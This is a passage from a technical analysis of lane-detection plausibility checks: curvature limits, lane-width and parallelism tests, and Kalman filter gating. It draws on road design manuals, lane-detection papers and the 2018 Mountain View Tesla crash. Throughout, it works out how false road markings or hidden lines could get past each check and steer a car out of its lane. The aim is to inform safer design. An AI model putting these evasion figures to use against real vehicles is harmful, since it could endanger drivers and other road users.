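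- Old rural bends may predate any modern manual. The British rules cover new and improved trunk roads, and an improved stretch can lead straight into an unimproved one.
- TxDOT has a separate table for temporary traffic control, and also allows detours to use the radii for slow streets where space is short. During roadworks, a crossover takes traffic through the central reserve to the other carriageway. The DMRB, the British design manual that includes CD 109, warns against using an existing gap that is too short for the design speed. Moving traffic 10 m sideways within 100 m takes two opposite arcs of 250 m radius.

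City streets also exceed the bound on κ₁. To illustrate their method for constructing parallel lines, Gackstatter and colleagues use a clothoid that starts at a radius of 100 m and has a curvature change of 0.0006 per square metre, nearly 30 times the bound in the worked case. With q at 0.6 m/s³, a car could follow it only at 36 km/h or less. They also tested their model on a city bend where the car turned at up to 10° per second, which corresponds to a radius of about 48 m at 30 km/h.

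A single limit loose enough for all these roads would be of little use on a motorway. A 50 m radius is normal on a loop, but at 110 km/h it would require a sideways acceleration of nearly twice gravity, more than an ordinary car's tyres can supply.

### What the limit still permits

Suppose that the true lane is straight and the estimate shows a bend of 500 m radius, exactly at the limit. For small angles, two curves that start together and in the same direction are

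d ≈ ½Δκs²

apart after a distance s, where Δκ is the difference between their curvatures. The car crosses its lane line when d equals the departure margin, so

s = √(2 × margin/Δκ)

With a margin of 0.735 m and a Δκ of 0.002, s is 27 m. At 110 km/h the car covers that in 0.89 seconds. At this distance, the approximation differs from the exact position on the circle by only about 0.2 mm.

The calculation assumes that the car follows the false curve exactly from the first metre, so it ignores steering lag, the time that the steering and the car take to respond. A real car would take longer, and a separate safeguard that limits steering rate and lateral acceleration could delay it further. The table repeats the calculation for bends and for a 2.7 m local lane with a margin of 0.285 m. All the false curves are within the curvature limits used above.

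| Road and speed | True lane | Estimated lane | Δκ, per metre | Distance to the line | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway, 110 km/h | Straight | 500 m bend | 0.002 | 27 m | 0.89 s |
| Motorway, 110 km/h | 1,000 m left bend | 500 m left bend | 0.001 | 38 m | 1.25 s |
| Motorway, 110 km/h | 1,000 m left bend | Straight | 0.001 | 38 m | 1.25 s |
| Motorway, 110 km/h | 1,000 m left bend | 500 m right bend | 0.003 | 22 m | 0.72 s |
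| Local road, 70 km/h | Straight | 180 m bend | 0.0056 | 10 m | 0.52 s |
| Local road, 70 km/h | 360 m left bend | Straight | 0.0028 | 14 m | 0.74 s |

All of these times are well under the driver's 2.5 seconds. If only one of the two lines is false and the software averages them, Δκ halves. The first case then takes 38 m and 1.25 seconds, which is still too little time for the driver.

An upper limit on curvature, however strict, cannot reject an estimate that shows a straight road where there is a bend. The backdoor attack described earlier causes this error by straightening detected bends.

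If the limit depends on speed, driving more slowly does not help much either. A curve at the limit always requires about the same sideways acceleration a, so the time the driver has to react before the car crosses the margin, √(2 × margin/a), is about the same at any speed. With a at 2.2 m/s², that is about 0.8 seconds in the motorway lane and 0.5 seconds in the local one. A slower car does cover less road in that time and would hit something less hard.

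The limit prevents abrupt swerves. If a false line shifts 1 m sideways within 10 m of road and then continues straight ahead, it needs two opposite arcs of 25 m radius, which even a loose motorway check will reject. Over 45 m, however, the same shift needs only gentler arcs of about 500 m radius. Curvature measures how sharply a line turns, but whether the car leaves its lane depends on how far sideways it has moved, and a small curvature error can produce any sideways distance if it lasts long enough.

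In the worked case, keeping the car in its lane for 2.5 seconds, or 76 m, would require a minimum radius of about 4,000 m. That limit would reject many real bends, including the 89 of 212 around Stuttgart with a radius of 1,000 m or less. It would even reject bends so gentle that British designers may leave out the transition. A false bend with a radius of 2,880 m would still carry the car to its lane line in 2.1 seconds.

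The bound on κ₁ can give the driver more time to react, but only if the software also compares frames. A circular arc in a single frame satisfies the bound because its curvature is constant, so κ₁ is zero. The software must therefore also check that, as the car moves forward, the curvature beside it grows no faster than a transition would allow. The sideways movement after t seconds is then at most qt³/6 at any speed. Crossing the motorway margin takes 1.9 seconds when q is 0.6 m/s³ and 2.45 seconds when q is 0.3 m/s³. The second figure is almost as long as the driver's reaction time.

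A check that strict would reject some real roads, because gentle bends may begin without a transition. The software therefore has to tolerate a small jump in curvature. If an attacker uses that jump to reach a 2,880 m radius and then tightens the bend at 0.6 m/s³, the time falls to 1.5 seconds.

Both bounds also miss a false lane that is straight but points the wrong way. Texas allows the centreline of a fast road to change direction by half a degree without a curve, and that of a slow road by one degree. At 110 km/h, half a degree moves the car 0.67 m sideways in 2.5 seconds, just short of the margin. At 45 mph (72 km/h) on the local road, one degree brings the car to the line in 0.8 seconds.

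## Lane-width and parallelism checks

Real lane lines usually stay a nearly constant distance apart, so a false line that passes the curvature limits may still not match the line on the other side of the lane. A width check measures the distance between the two lines, and a parallelism check tests whether that distance stays the same ahead of the car.

### Measuring a pair of lines

Both checks start from the difference between the left and right polynomials:

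w(x) = y_left(x) − y_right(x) = Δc₀ + Δc₁x + Δc₂x² + Δc₃x³

Each Δ is a left coefficient minus the matching right one. The software can apply three tests to this curve:

- The width w(x) must lie between a minimum and a maximum at several distances, for example 5, 20 and 50 m ahead.
- The slope of w(x), which is the difference in heading between the lines in radians, must be close to zero.
- The difference in curvature, 2Δc₂ beside the car, must also be close to zero.

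This formula measures the width at a right angle to the car's direction, so it overestimates the width when the lane runs at an angle to the car. A 3.6 m lane that turns 15° away from the car's direction measures 3.73 m. *Lane Detection using Graph Search and Geometric Constraints for Formula Student Driverless* (2024), written for student-built driverless racing cars, avoids the problem by matching points on the two boundaries and checking that the distance between each matched pair is within the limits. The matches at the far end can still be too long while the software is extending the boundaries, so it recomputes them after each extension. The earlier matches stay fixed, and if one breaks a limit, the software can abandon that pair of boundaries.

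Parallel lane lines have different curvatures on a bend. If one line has radius R, a parallel line at distance Δr has radius R + Δr (Gackstatter, Heinemann and colleagues, *Fusion of Clothoid Segments for a More Accurate and Updated Prediction*). For a 3.6 m lane, the difference in curvature is about 0.000014 per metre on a bend of 500 m radius, which is too small for a camera to detect, but about 0.0014 per metre on a loop of 50 m radius. A parallelism check therefore needs a larger curvature tolerance on tighter bends.

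Noise affects the three tests very differently. Fitting a parabola to each line, using the ten points per line from earlier (5 to 50 m ahead, with a random error of 5 cm each), gives a width with a typical error of 3 cm in the middle of that stretch, 27.5 m ahead, and 6 cm at its far end. The difference in heading has a typical error of 0.4° beside the car but only 0.09° in the middle, so the middle is the better place to test it. With a tolerance of 1°, a test beside the car would reject about one good frame in eighty, and a test in the middle would reject almost none.

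### How wide real lanes are

The standard American freeway lane is 12 ft (3.66 m) wide. FHWA's *Use of Narrow Lanes and Narrow Shoulders on Freeways* describes authorities narrowing lanes to 11 ft (3.35 m) or 10.5 ft (3.20 m) to fit an extra lane on the same road. They cannot narrow lanes much further where trucks use them, because American trucks are allowed to be 2.6 m wide, excluding mirrors. In Germany, the most common motorway lane width is 3.5 m, according to *Multi-Lane Perception Using Feature Fusion Based on GraphSLAM*.

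Lane widths vary more on streets. National Academies' *Designing for Target Speed, Volume 1* (2026) analyzes American roads with speed limits of 25 to 40 mph (40 to 64 km/h). On 2,232 segments with kerbs and two lanes each way, lanes averaged 3.33 m wide, with a standard deviation of 0.27 m. The sample excludes lanes narrower than 2.4 m or wider than 4 m. Several of the widest lanes in the full database included unmarked parking, which a camera would also measure as part of the lane.

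A band of 2.7 to 4.5 m would accept nearly all of these lanes, with some margin for noise. The calculations below use this band.

### What a width limit allows

The controller steers by the average of the two lane lines, but the width and parallelism checks use only the difference between them. Any lane centre is compatible with any width, so a width limit restricts the lane centre only if at least one of the two lines is correct.

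Suppose the right line is true and the left one is false. In the worked case, the false line can lie up to 0.9 m too far in or out before the width leaves the band. The lane centre therefore moves by at most half of that, 0.45 m, which is less than the departure margin of 0.735 m. This limit holds for any shape of false line, because a tilt or bend that lasts long enough also changes the width. With one true line, parallelism tests mainly detect the fault sooner, especially when the camera sees only a short stretch of road.

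The two limits of the band do not matter equally. If the false line lies inside the real lane, the estimated lane does too, and a car centred in it stays between the real lines as long as the estimated lane is wider than the car. The lower limit therefore only has to exceed the vehicle width of 2.13 m. A false line outside the real lane is more dangerous. It moves the centre by half the extra width, so the car stays in its lane only if

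upper limit < 2 × lane width − vehicle width

| Lane | Width | Departure margin | Highest safe upper limit | Shift that a 4.5 m limit allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard US freeway | 3.66 m | 0.77 m | 5.19 m | 0.42 m |
| Worked case | 3.60 m | 0.74 m | 5.07 m | 0.45 m |
| Common German motorway | 3.50 m | 0.69 m | 4.87 m | 0.50 m |
| Average US street in the sample | 3.33 m | 0.60 m | 4.53 m | 0.59 m |
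| Narrowed US freeway | 3.20 m | 0.54 m | 4.27 m | 0.65 m |
| Local lane | 2.70 m | 0.29 m | 3.27 m | 0.90 m |

A 4.5 m limit protects lanes wider than about 3.3 m, but in the local lane it allows a shift of three times the margin. Even a tolerance of 0.9 m around the local lane's true width would allow a shift of 0.45 m, which still exceeds the margin. A limit of 3.27 m would protect the local lane, but it would reject a lane of average width in the American sample.

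A better reference is the lane's measured width over the last few seconds. If the software accepts changes of up to 0.5 m from a correct measurement, one false line moves the centre by at most 0.25 m, just inside the margin of the local lane. However, the recent width has to be correct to begin with and has to follow real changes in the road. An attacker could widen the detected lane slowly enough for the reference to follow.

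Width and parallelism checks miss errors in which both detected lines move or bend together, because the lines' spacing and parallelism stay normal. Sato and colleagues' road patch causes this kind of error by bending both lines together.

The neighbouring lanes offer some help here. If both lines of the car's lane move 0.8 m to the left while the outer lines stay put, the left lane appears 0.8 m too narrow and the right lane 0.8 m too wide. The 2.7 to 4.5 m band would still accept both, even though 0.8 m exceeds the margin. To catch the shift, the tolerance for neighbouring lanes would have to be about 0.7 m. That looks feasible close to the car but not far ahead. *Multi-Lane Perception Using Feature Fusion Based on GraphSLAM* reports a typical error for neighbouring lanes of 0.21 m beside the car and 0.66 m at 100 m in German motorway tests. The test vehicle also needed a second, experimental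 camera to see the neighbouring lines, because its production camera reported only the two lines of its own lane.

### Parallelism built into the fit

The tests above reject a bad pair of lines after fitting. Software can instead force the lines to be parallel during fitting. The method in *Multi-Lane Perception Using Feature Fusion Based on GraphSLAM* fits one base clothoid to the headings of all the detected points and lets the lines differ only in their sideways offset. Two lines then have five free parameters in total instead of eight.

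Abramov and colleagues reach the same count with equality constraints, which the fitted curves must meet exactly. These constraints require neighbouring lines to have the same heading at chosen distances. Three constraints are enough for two cubics, and each further piece of a spline adds one.

The type of marking determines where these conditions apply. A narrow dashed line normally separates lanes that continue together, so the software makes its estimate of that line parallel to the lines on either side. A solid line, or the wide block markings that some countries use at exits and entrances, may separate lanes that go different ways, so the software does not require the next line beyond it to be parallel. This works well on real roads, but someone who paints a false line can choose its type and therefore whether the software applies the parallelism condition to it.

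A constraint can also be soft, so that breaking it adds a penalty to the fit. The GraphSLAM method uses other traffic as evidence of where the lanes are. It places an assumed lane line half a lane width to each side of every tracked vehicle ahead, and a soft constraint keeps each pair of lines close to one lane width apart. The lane width comes from the production camera when available, and is otherwise set to 3.5 m. A false line that changes the camera's lane-width estimate would therefore also move the lines inferred from traffic.

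Building parallelism into the fit hides the disagreement that a parallelism test is meant to detect. Suppose the right line is true and straight, and the left one is false and tilts outwards by 1.5°, with equally many points on each. Separate fits differ by 1.5°, so a 1° tolerance rejects the pair. If the fit uses a shared shape, both lines tilt by 0.75° and are exactly parallel, so they pass. That tilt is more than the 0.55° that takes the car to its lane line in 2.5 seconds. The fitted width of 4.3 m also passes, although it would exceed 4.5 m after another 7 m of road.

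The fault now shows up in the residuals, the distances between the detected points and the fitted lines. They reach about 30 cm at the ends of the stretch, far above the 5 cm of ordinary noise. Software that fits a shared shape should therefore check the residuals or compare separate fits first. The GraphSLAM method removes outliers when it fits the base clothoid, which helps if several true lines outnumber one false line, but not if there is only one of each.

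Merging two lines can also favour the false one. Gackstatter and colleagues shift both lines of the lane to a common starting point and average their curvatures. If the camera sees one line farther ahead than the other, they instead average the lines' total changes of direction, weighting each by its length raised to a chosen power. This makes sense when both lines are real, since the longer one contains more information about the road. But if a clean false line is visible for 50 m and the worn real line opposite it for only 30 m, the false line gets 62% of the weight with a power of one and 74% with a power of two.

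### When one line is hidden

A pair test needs two lines, which many roads lack. In the American street sample, 1,250 of the 2,232 segments had no edge line. The US manual on road markings requires edge lines on freeways, expressways and busy rural main roads, but leaves them optional on many streets. Even where a road has both lines, one may be hidden.

The usual remedy is to copy the visible line across the lane. ELAS, an open-source system that Berriel, de Aguiar and colleagues (2018), in *Ego-Lane Analysis System (ELAS)*, developed in Brazil, shows how this works in detail. For each frame it does the following:

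1. It finds straight line segments near the car, keeps those within 15° of the most common direction, and sorts them into left and right according to the car's position. It then picks the best candidate on each side.
2. It compares each candidate's position and angle with the average of up to ten accepted earlier ones, and rejects a candidate that is too far off.
3. If one side has no candidate left, it projects the line on the other side across the lane, using the lane width from the previous frame.
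4. It averages the two lines into one measurement with a position, a direction and a width.
5. It passes this measurement to a Kalman filter. If one of the lines was a projection, the filter leaves its stored width unchanged.

Freezing the width is sensible because a copied line contains no new information about the width. But the rebuilt pair is always parallel and has the remembered width, so it will pass any width or parallelism test applied after step 3.

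ELAS checks for paint under the lines by scoring each line on how many bright marking pixels lie on or near it. It accepts the measurement if the two scores add up to more than a threshold. A high score for a visible line can therefore make up for a low score for a line the software has drawn over bare asphalt. Requiring a minimum score for each line would prevent this, but it would also defeat the purpose of rebuilding hidden lines.

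In the worked case, positions are in metres to the left of the true lane centre, and the false line is 0.8 m inside the real left line.

| Situation | Left line | Right line | Width | Lane centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both real lines visible | +1.8 | −1.8 | 3.6 | 0 |
| False left line, right line visible | +1.0 | −1.8 | 2.8 | −0.4 |
| Right line hidden | +1.8 | −1.8 (rebuilt) | 3.6 | 0 |
| False left line, right line hidden | +1.0 | −2.6 (rebuilt) | 3.6 | −0.8 |

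Hiding the right line adds error only because it removes the only independent evidence against the false left line. The error in the lane centre doubles to 0.8 m, which takes the car over its right lane line, yet the width looks better, at exactly 3.6 m instead of 2.8 m. Direction errors double too. To turn the path by 0.55°, one line has to tilt by 1.1° when both are visible, but only by 0.55° when it is the only visible line.

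ELAS treats everything to the left of the car as a candidate for the left line, so only the car's position limits how far inside the lane a false left line can lie. The error can reach 1.8 m. ELAS is also designed to favour inner lines over outer ones, so that it picks the inner stripe of a double marking and avoids kerbs. This would favour a false line inside the lane even if the real line next to it were still visible.

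The comparison with earlier candidates in step 2 offers some protection against a sudden switch. If the left line jumps by more than the threshold, ELAS rejects it. After ten rejections in a row, however, ELAS accepts the new line as real and resets its filters so that the estimate changes at once. This rule exists because the lane sometimes does change abruptly, as when the driver moves into the next one. At 20 frames a second, ten frames take half a second, during which a car at 110 km/h travels 15 m, so an attacker would have to make the false line 15 m longer.

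A wrong width can also outlast the false marking that caused it. Suppose a false left line 0.8 m outside the real one widens the estimated lane to 4.4 m, which passes the width test. The false line then ends where the real left line has worn away. The software rebuilds the left line from the right one using the remembered 4.4 m, so the lane centre stays 0.4 m too far left until the camera detects a left line again. Gradually returning the width to a typical value for the road would make this error fade, but would cause a small error on roads with unusually wide lanes.

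Berriel and colleagues tested ELAS on more than 15,000 frames from Brazilian cities and highways, including scenes with faded markings. The average error in the lane centre was 0.9% of the lane width, or about 3 cm in a 3.6 m lane. This is good evidence that the method works on ordinary roads, but the recordings contained no deliberate false markings.

### Exits, merges and tapers

Real lanes also change width. At an exit, the edge line may follow the slip road while the car continues straight. At a merge, two lanes become one, and at a taper a lane narrows until it ends. If a 3.6 m lane tapers to nothing over 200 m, its width falls below 2.7 m after 50 m. A width test with a 2.7 m minimum would then fail for the rest of the taper, which takes almost five seconds to drive at 110 km/h. The lines differ in heading by only 1°, so a parallelism test might not detect the taper.

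*OpenLKA* (2025), a dataset of drives with commercial lane-keeping systems, reports that changes in the lane lines often caused the systems to disengage. In one recording, the right lane line split between a main road and a side road. The system's detection probability for that line fell below 0.2, and the car veered right. In another, two roads merged into one. The detection probabilities for both lines stayed stable, but the car again veered right because the camera had picked the wrong line, and the lane width suddenly changed.

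The merge shows why width tests are useful. The detector assigned high confidence to a line that really existed, so its confidence gave no warning. Comparing the lane width with the previous width could have caught the mistake, but it would not have shown which line was wrong, because a pair test compares the two lines only with each other.

*In-Vehicle Traffic Assist* (Nath, Mills and Van Hoecke, 2019), a Ford patent application, describes a method that does identify the wrong line. The software compares each line with the path the car is already following. If a line is not parallel to the path at the expected distance, the software gives it a low confidence and treats it as missing, however clearly it shows in the image. In the main example, the right line curves away into an exit ramp. The left line still fits the path, so the car continues past the exit using that line alone.

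It may do so only for a limited time, and only if it is close to the planned path and the path is fairly straight. The time allowed depends on how reliable the remaining line is and whether the existing path reaches far enough ahead, for example three seconds. If the remaining line is unreliable or the predicted sideways acceleration is too high, the software gives no extra time and hands control back to the driver.

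Comparing detected lines with the estimated path works as long as the path is already correct. If a false line has distorted the estimated path, the real line no longer fits and the software drops it. Which line the software rejects then depends on the order in which the camera detects them, as in Huang and Teller's basis-curve method.

Older versions of openpilot gave less weight to lane lines that were unusually far apart. The less weight the lines had, the more openpilot followed the path predicted by its neural network, as *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering* (2021) explains. At an exit, this is a smoother response than rejecting the lines. It helps against an attack only if the predicted path is better than the lines, and the network computes both from the same image.

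### The Mountain View crash

On 23 March 2018, a Tesla Model X using the Autopilot driver-assistance system crashed in Mountain View, California, and its driver died. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation report, *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation*, the car was travelling south on US Highway 101 in the second lane from the left. The leftmost lane was an exit to another highway. A paved gore area separated the two lanes, which the NTSB defines as a triangle bounded by white lines where an exit or entrance lane meets the main road. The car moved left into the gore and hit the crash cushion of a concrete barrier at the gore's end at about 71 mph (114 km/h).

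According to GlobalSpec's *Tesla crash*, a trade-press account of the Board's findings, Autopilot "lost acquisition of lane lines" and began to follow lines to the left, into the gore. About 3.5 seconds before the crash, it again detected a right-hand line with high confidence. By then the car was nearly centred in the gore and was tracking the 8-inch-wide (20 cm) lines on both sides. The forward-collision warning gave no alert, the automatic emergency brakes did not engage, and the driver did not brake or steer.

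The NTSB named two probable causes: Autopilot steered the car into the gore because of its limitations, and the driver failed to respond. The driver was probably distracted by a phone game and relied too much on Autopilot. Both lines were real, clearly visible markings that nobody had tampered with, but the space between them was not a lane.

A gore is difficult for a width test because its width grows from zero and passes through every normal lane width. If its sides diverge by 2°, for example, it is between 2.7 and 4.5 m wide along a 52 m stretch. At the speed of the crash, a car crosses that stretch in 1.6 seconds, and the width alone looks normal the whole time. A parallelism test with a 1° tolerance would reject the lines throughout, and a comparison with earlier widths would show the supposed lane widening by more than a metre every second.

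## Kalman filters and the rejection of sudden jumps

To judge whether a lane estimate has jumped, the software needs to predict where the lane should be. Ernst Dickmanns, who came from control engineering, built road tracking around such predictions in the 1980s. *Dynamic Vision for Perception and Control of Motion* (Dickmanns and Wuensche, 1999) reports that earlier experimental vehicles stood still for about a quarter of an hour while a computer interpreted each image from scratch. Dickmanns chose simple scenes and processed more than ten images a second, so that little changed from one to the next. Vehicles are heavy and "do not jump around", so the software could predict where the markings would appear and search only there.

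In *Recursive 3-D road and relative ego-state recognition*, Dickmanns and Mysliwetz (1992) estimated nine quantities describing the road and the vehicle, including the road's horizontal and vertical curvature. They updated all the estimates 25 times a second on five Intel 286 and 386 processors, in a five-ton van on a hilly country road.

### Predicting the lane

The state is the set of numbers that the filter tracks. For a lane on flat ground it can be

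x = (y₀, ψ, κ₀, κ₁, w)

where y₀ is the lateral offset of the lane centre from the car, positive to the left, and ψ is the lane's direction relative to the car. κ₀ and κ₁ are the clothoid's curvature and its change per metre, and w is the lane width. Not every filter includes the width, but Dickmanns' group added it in a later system, described in *An All-Transputer Visual Autobahn-Autopilot/copilot*.

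A clothoid describes how the road changes with distance. If the vehicle's speed is known, it also gives the change over time. The group's account, *Road recognition and vehicle guidance*, calls this a key to the group's success. It helped the van reach 96 km/h on an empty stretch of Autobahn in 1987.

Suppose the car travels a distance d = vΔt between two frames and turns left by ωΔt, where ω is the yaw rate, the speed of turning that a gyroscope measures. The predicted values are then

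y₀ + ψd for the offset,

ψ + κ₀d − ωΔt for the direction,

κ₀ + κ₁d for the curvature,

while κ₁ and w stay as they were. These equations leave out terms in d², which amount to about 2 mm per frame on a 500 m bend in the worked case. A heading error of 0.55° changes the predicted offset by 15 mm per frame. A filter that knows the heading therefore expects this drift and does not mistake it for a fault.

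The filter also tracks how uncertain its estimate is. It stores this in a matrix P, which has the variance of each quantity on its diagonal and their covariances elsewhere. Predicting adds uncertainty:

P⁻ = FPFᵀ + Q

F is the matrix form of the prediction equations, and the superscript minus sign marks a value from before the new measurement. Q is the process noise, which the designer sets to allow for changes the equations don't predict, such as a new κ₁ where one clothoid meets the next.

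### Correcting the prediction

A new camera frame provides a measurement z. In the system that Lundquist and Schön, in *Joint Ego-Motion and Road Geometry Estimation*, tested on Swedish roads, the camera supplies four numbers: curvature, direction, lane width and the distance to the left line. A matrix H converts the state into the values that the camera should report. The update then has four steps:

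ν = z − Hx⁻

S = HP⁻Hᵀ + R

K = P⁻HᵀS⁻¹

x = x⁻ + Kν

The innovation ν is the difference between the measurement and the prediction. Its covariance when everything is working normally, S, combines the uncertainty of the prediction with R, the measurement noise. The gain K determines how much of the innovation goes into the new estimate. The filter then reduces its uncertainty to P = (I − KH)P⁻, where I is the identity matrix.

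With a single measured quantity, the matrices become ordinary numbers. If the prediction has variance p and the measurement has variance r, then S = p + r and K = p/(p + r). The calculations below use an innovation spread √S of 0.1 m and a gain K of 0.1. These values imply a standard deviation of 3.2 cm for the prediction and 9.5 cm for the measurement.

### A plain filter follows the jump

These equations do not reject any measurements. The gain depends on P and R but not on the innovation, so an implausible measurement gets the same weight as a plausible one.

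If both detected lines jump 1 m to the left onto false paint and stay there, a filter that tracks only the offset of the lane centre, with a gain of 0.1, moves its estimate 10 cm in the first frame and 19 cm by the second. After 13 frames, or 0.65 seconds, the estimate has moved 0.75 m, which is more than the departure margin. The filter has smoothed the sudden error, which makes it easier for the controller to follow.

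Berriel and colleagues describe the Kalman filter in ELAS as a smoother. Heidarizadeh (2021), in *Preprocessing Methods of Lane Detection and Tracking for Autonomous Driving*, warns that a Kalman filter cannot reject outliers and suggests the extended Kalman filter to reduce the problem. But the extended version follows false measurements in the same way, because it uses the same update and only replaces curved relationships with straight-line approximations.

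Lundquist and Schön compared three extended Kalman filters. At one point on a rural road, two of them seem to follow an incorrect curvature from the camera. The third used a different road model, which ties the road's curvature to the bend the car is actually driving. Over 34 minutes of rural driving, its root mean square curvature error was 0.0011 per metre, compared with 0.0020 and 0.0028 for the other two and 0.0036 for the camera alone.

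The car's own motion is good evidence about the road when a competent driver is steering, but much weaker evidence when the lane-keeping system is. If the system has briefly followed a false bend, the car's yaw rate will agree with that bend.

### Adding a gate

To reject a measurement, the software needs an additional test between computing S and applying the correction. The usual one is

d² = νᵀS⁻¹ν

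For one measured quantity, d² is ν²/S, the squared innovation divided by its predicted variance. If the filter's model is right and the errors are normally distributed, d² follows a chi-square distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are measured quantities. The designer chooses what fraction of good measurements to reject, looks up the matching threshold and rejects any measurement whose d² exceeds it.

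| Measured quantities | Threshold that rejects 5% of good frames | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.84 | 6.63 | 10.83 |
| Two | 5.99 | 9.21 | 13.82 |
| Three | 7.81 | 11.34 | 16.27 |
| Good frames lost at 20 frames a second | One a second | One every 5 s | One every 50 s |

The rates in the table are best cases. *Recursive Distributed Collaborative Aided Inertial Navigation* (2024) points out that the test doesn't require knowing the true state but does rely on consistent estimates, meaning the filter's stated uncertainty must match its real errors. Lane detectors probably also make large errors more often than a normal distribution predicts.

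The worked example uses a predicted offset of zero and a threshold of 6.63. The two frames in the table are separate cases with the same prediction.

| Measured offset | Innovation | d² | Result | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m | 1.0 m | 1.0²/0.1² = 100 | Rejected | 0 |
| 0.2 m | 0.2 m | 0.2²/0.1² = 4 | Accepted | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 m |

The gate accepts any innovation up to 0.26 m. A stricter threshold of 3.84 would reject the 0.2 m shift too, but it would also reject one good frame every second. Losing single frames does little harm, since the prediction is accurate over 50 milliseconds. No gate of this kind can reject the smaller shift without also rejecting ordinary noise of the same size, and repeated small shifts can add up.

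### Testing several quantities together

When a camera measures offset, direction and curvature, a gate can test all three jointly, with three degrees of freedom. *Towards 6G Single-Anchor Vehicle Localization Exploiting Radio-Reflective Road Markings in Tunnel Environments* (2026) uses such a gate, with three measured quantities per echo, to match radio echoes from special road markings to markings already being tracked.

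A joint test can detect faults that separate tests miss. If the errors are independent and each of the three innovations is twice its standard deviation, each has a d² of 4 and passes a 1% test on its own. Their sum is 12, which exceeds the joint threshold of 11.34. But the joint test is weaker against a jump in one quantity. When direction and curvature match the prediction exactly, it accepts an offset innovation of up to 0.34 m, compared with 0.26 m for the separate test.

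However, the errors are rarely independent. When software fits a straight line to ten points between 5 and 50 m ahead, a line that is too far left beside the car usually also points too far right, because it pivots around the middle of the points. The errors in offset and slope have a correlation of −0.89. If measurement noise makes up most of S, innovations of two standard deviations in both quantities give a d² of 4.2 when their signs are opposite and 70 when they are the same. The threshold for two quantities is 9.21, so the gate accepts the opposite-sign errors that pivoting usually produces and rejects the same-sign ones. Setting the off-diagonal entries of R to zero discards this correlation.

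Testing the quantities separately lets the filter keep the good part of a measurement. *Reformulating AI-based Multi-Object Relative State Estimation for Aleatoric Uncertainty-based Outlier Rejection* (2026) does this for the position and rotation of objects that a neural network detects. A lane filter could likewise reject an implausible curvature and still use the offset from the same frame.

### How the noise settings change the gate

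The gate's width depends on S, and therefore on noise settings that designers usually choose for other reasons. Lundquist and Schön had to set 20 of them, for ten states and ten measured signals. They started from physical intuition, then adjusted the values to minimise the curvature error on recorded drives. This is a sensible way to get an accurate estimate in ordinary traffic, but it does not account for which measurements a gate with the same settings would accept.

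The following table shows a filter that tracks only the offset and predicts that the offset stays constant, after the filter's uncertainty has settled. The noise values are standard deviations, and the gate uses the 1% threshold.

| Process noise per frame | Measurement noise | Gain | Gate | Largest move from one accepted frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cm | 9.5 cm | 0.10 | ±26 cm | 2.6 cm |
| 1 cm | 4.7 cm | 0.19 | ±14 cm | 2.6 cm |
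| 1 cm | 19 cm | 0.05 | ±50 cm | 2.6 cm |
| 5 cm | 9.5 cm | 0.41 | ±32 cm | 12.9 cm |

In this simple filter, halving the measurement noise makes the gate much stricter but also raises the gain, and the two effects cancel exactly. One accepted measurement can move the estimate by at most √6.63, or about 2.6, times the process noise. The process noise therefore matters more for security, and designers raise it when the filter reacts too slowly to real bends.

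The cancellation fails if the measurement noise changes from frame to frame. In the 2026 object-tracking method, a neural network predicts the uncertainty of each of its measurements, and the filter uses that as R. Many lane detectors, including the one in openpilot in 2019, also output an uncertainty. If the filter in the top row receives a measurement whose reported uncertainty is almost zero, the gate narrows to ±8 cm, but the gain rises to nearly 1. A false measurement just inside the gate then moves the estimate by 8 cm instead of 2.6 cm. A minimum value for R would prevent this.

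### Missed frames widen the gate

When the software rejects a measurement or the camera finds no line, the filter predicts without correcting, so its uncertainty grows. S grows with it, which widens the gate. The gate has to widen for the filter to find the lane again after a gap, but a wider gate is also more likely to accept a false line.

For the next table, the filter also tracks the lane's direction, which is uncertain by 0.2° when the measurements stop. The other values are the same as in the worked case. The calculation ignores any further growth in this uncertainty and any correlation between direction and offset.

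| Missed frames | Time | Innovation spread | Gate | Gain for the next accepted frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 s | 0.10 m | ±0.26 m | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.5 s | 0.12 m | ±0.30 m | 0.35 |
| 20 | 1 s | 0.15 m | ±0.39 m | 0.61 |
| 50 | 2.5 s | 0.29 m | ±0.76 m | 0.90 |
| 70 | 3.5 s | 0.40 m | ±1.02 m | 0.94 |

Most of the growth comes from the direction, because a small angle becomes a large sideways distance after tens of metres. After rejecting the 1 m jump for 3.5 seconds, the filter accepts it. The gain is by then so high that the estimate moves 0.94 m in a single frame, whereas a plain filter would have spread the move over about a second. Car designers can cap the gain or the gate, or use a separate rule for resetting the filter.

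Missing lines can also cause the gap, even if the filter rejects no measurements. If the real lines are covered or worn away for 50 frames, or 76 m at 110 km/h, the gate nearly triples in width for whatever line appears next.

### Real lane filters

Few published lane filters use the standard chi-square gate. Older ones often get a similar effect by limiting where they search for markings. Sahli, De Muynck and Cornelis (1996), in *A Kalman Filter-Based Update Scheme for Road Following*, track the offset, direction and curvature of a marking together with the camera's height and tilt, because a small error in the tilt causes a large error in the road's position. For each new frame, they project the predicted markings into the image, draw a search window around each one and look for edges only inside the windows.

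Markings outside the window have no effect, whether false or real, because the software never detects them. It therefore has no way to detect that it has missed a real one. A gate applied after detection leaves the rejected measurement available for other checks, such as counting how often the same line reappears. The method of Sahli and colleagues can restart the search over the whole image if it detects an inconsistency.

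Gackstatter and colleagues run a separate extended Kalman filter for each line, with eight states that include the line's sideways velocity and acceleration relative to the car. A detected line reaches a filter only if it passes a selection step that combines a jump test with a width check. It must be close to a line already in the model and at a suitable distance from both the car's centre and the neighbouring line.

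Cudrano and colleagues use a filter with only three states: the car's heading relative to the lane, the lane width, and the offset as a fraction of that width. The software measures the points where the left and right lane lines cross a line drawn sideways through the car.

The jump test in ELAS uses a fixed limit of 15 for both position and angle, which Berriel and colleagues chose by experiment. An attacker cannot widen a fixed limit by hiding the lines for a while, but the limit also can't adapt to a noisy camera or a long gap.

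Zeus, a self-driving car built by students at the University of Toronto, shows the simplest kind of prediction. As *Building a Winning Self-Driving Car in Six Months* explains, its filter tracks the three coefficients of a parabola for the lane centre and predicts that they stay the same:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + noise

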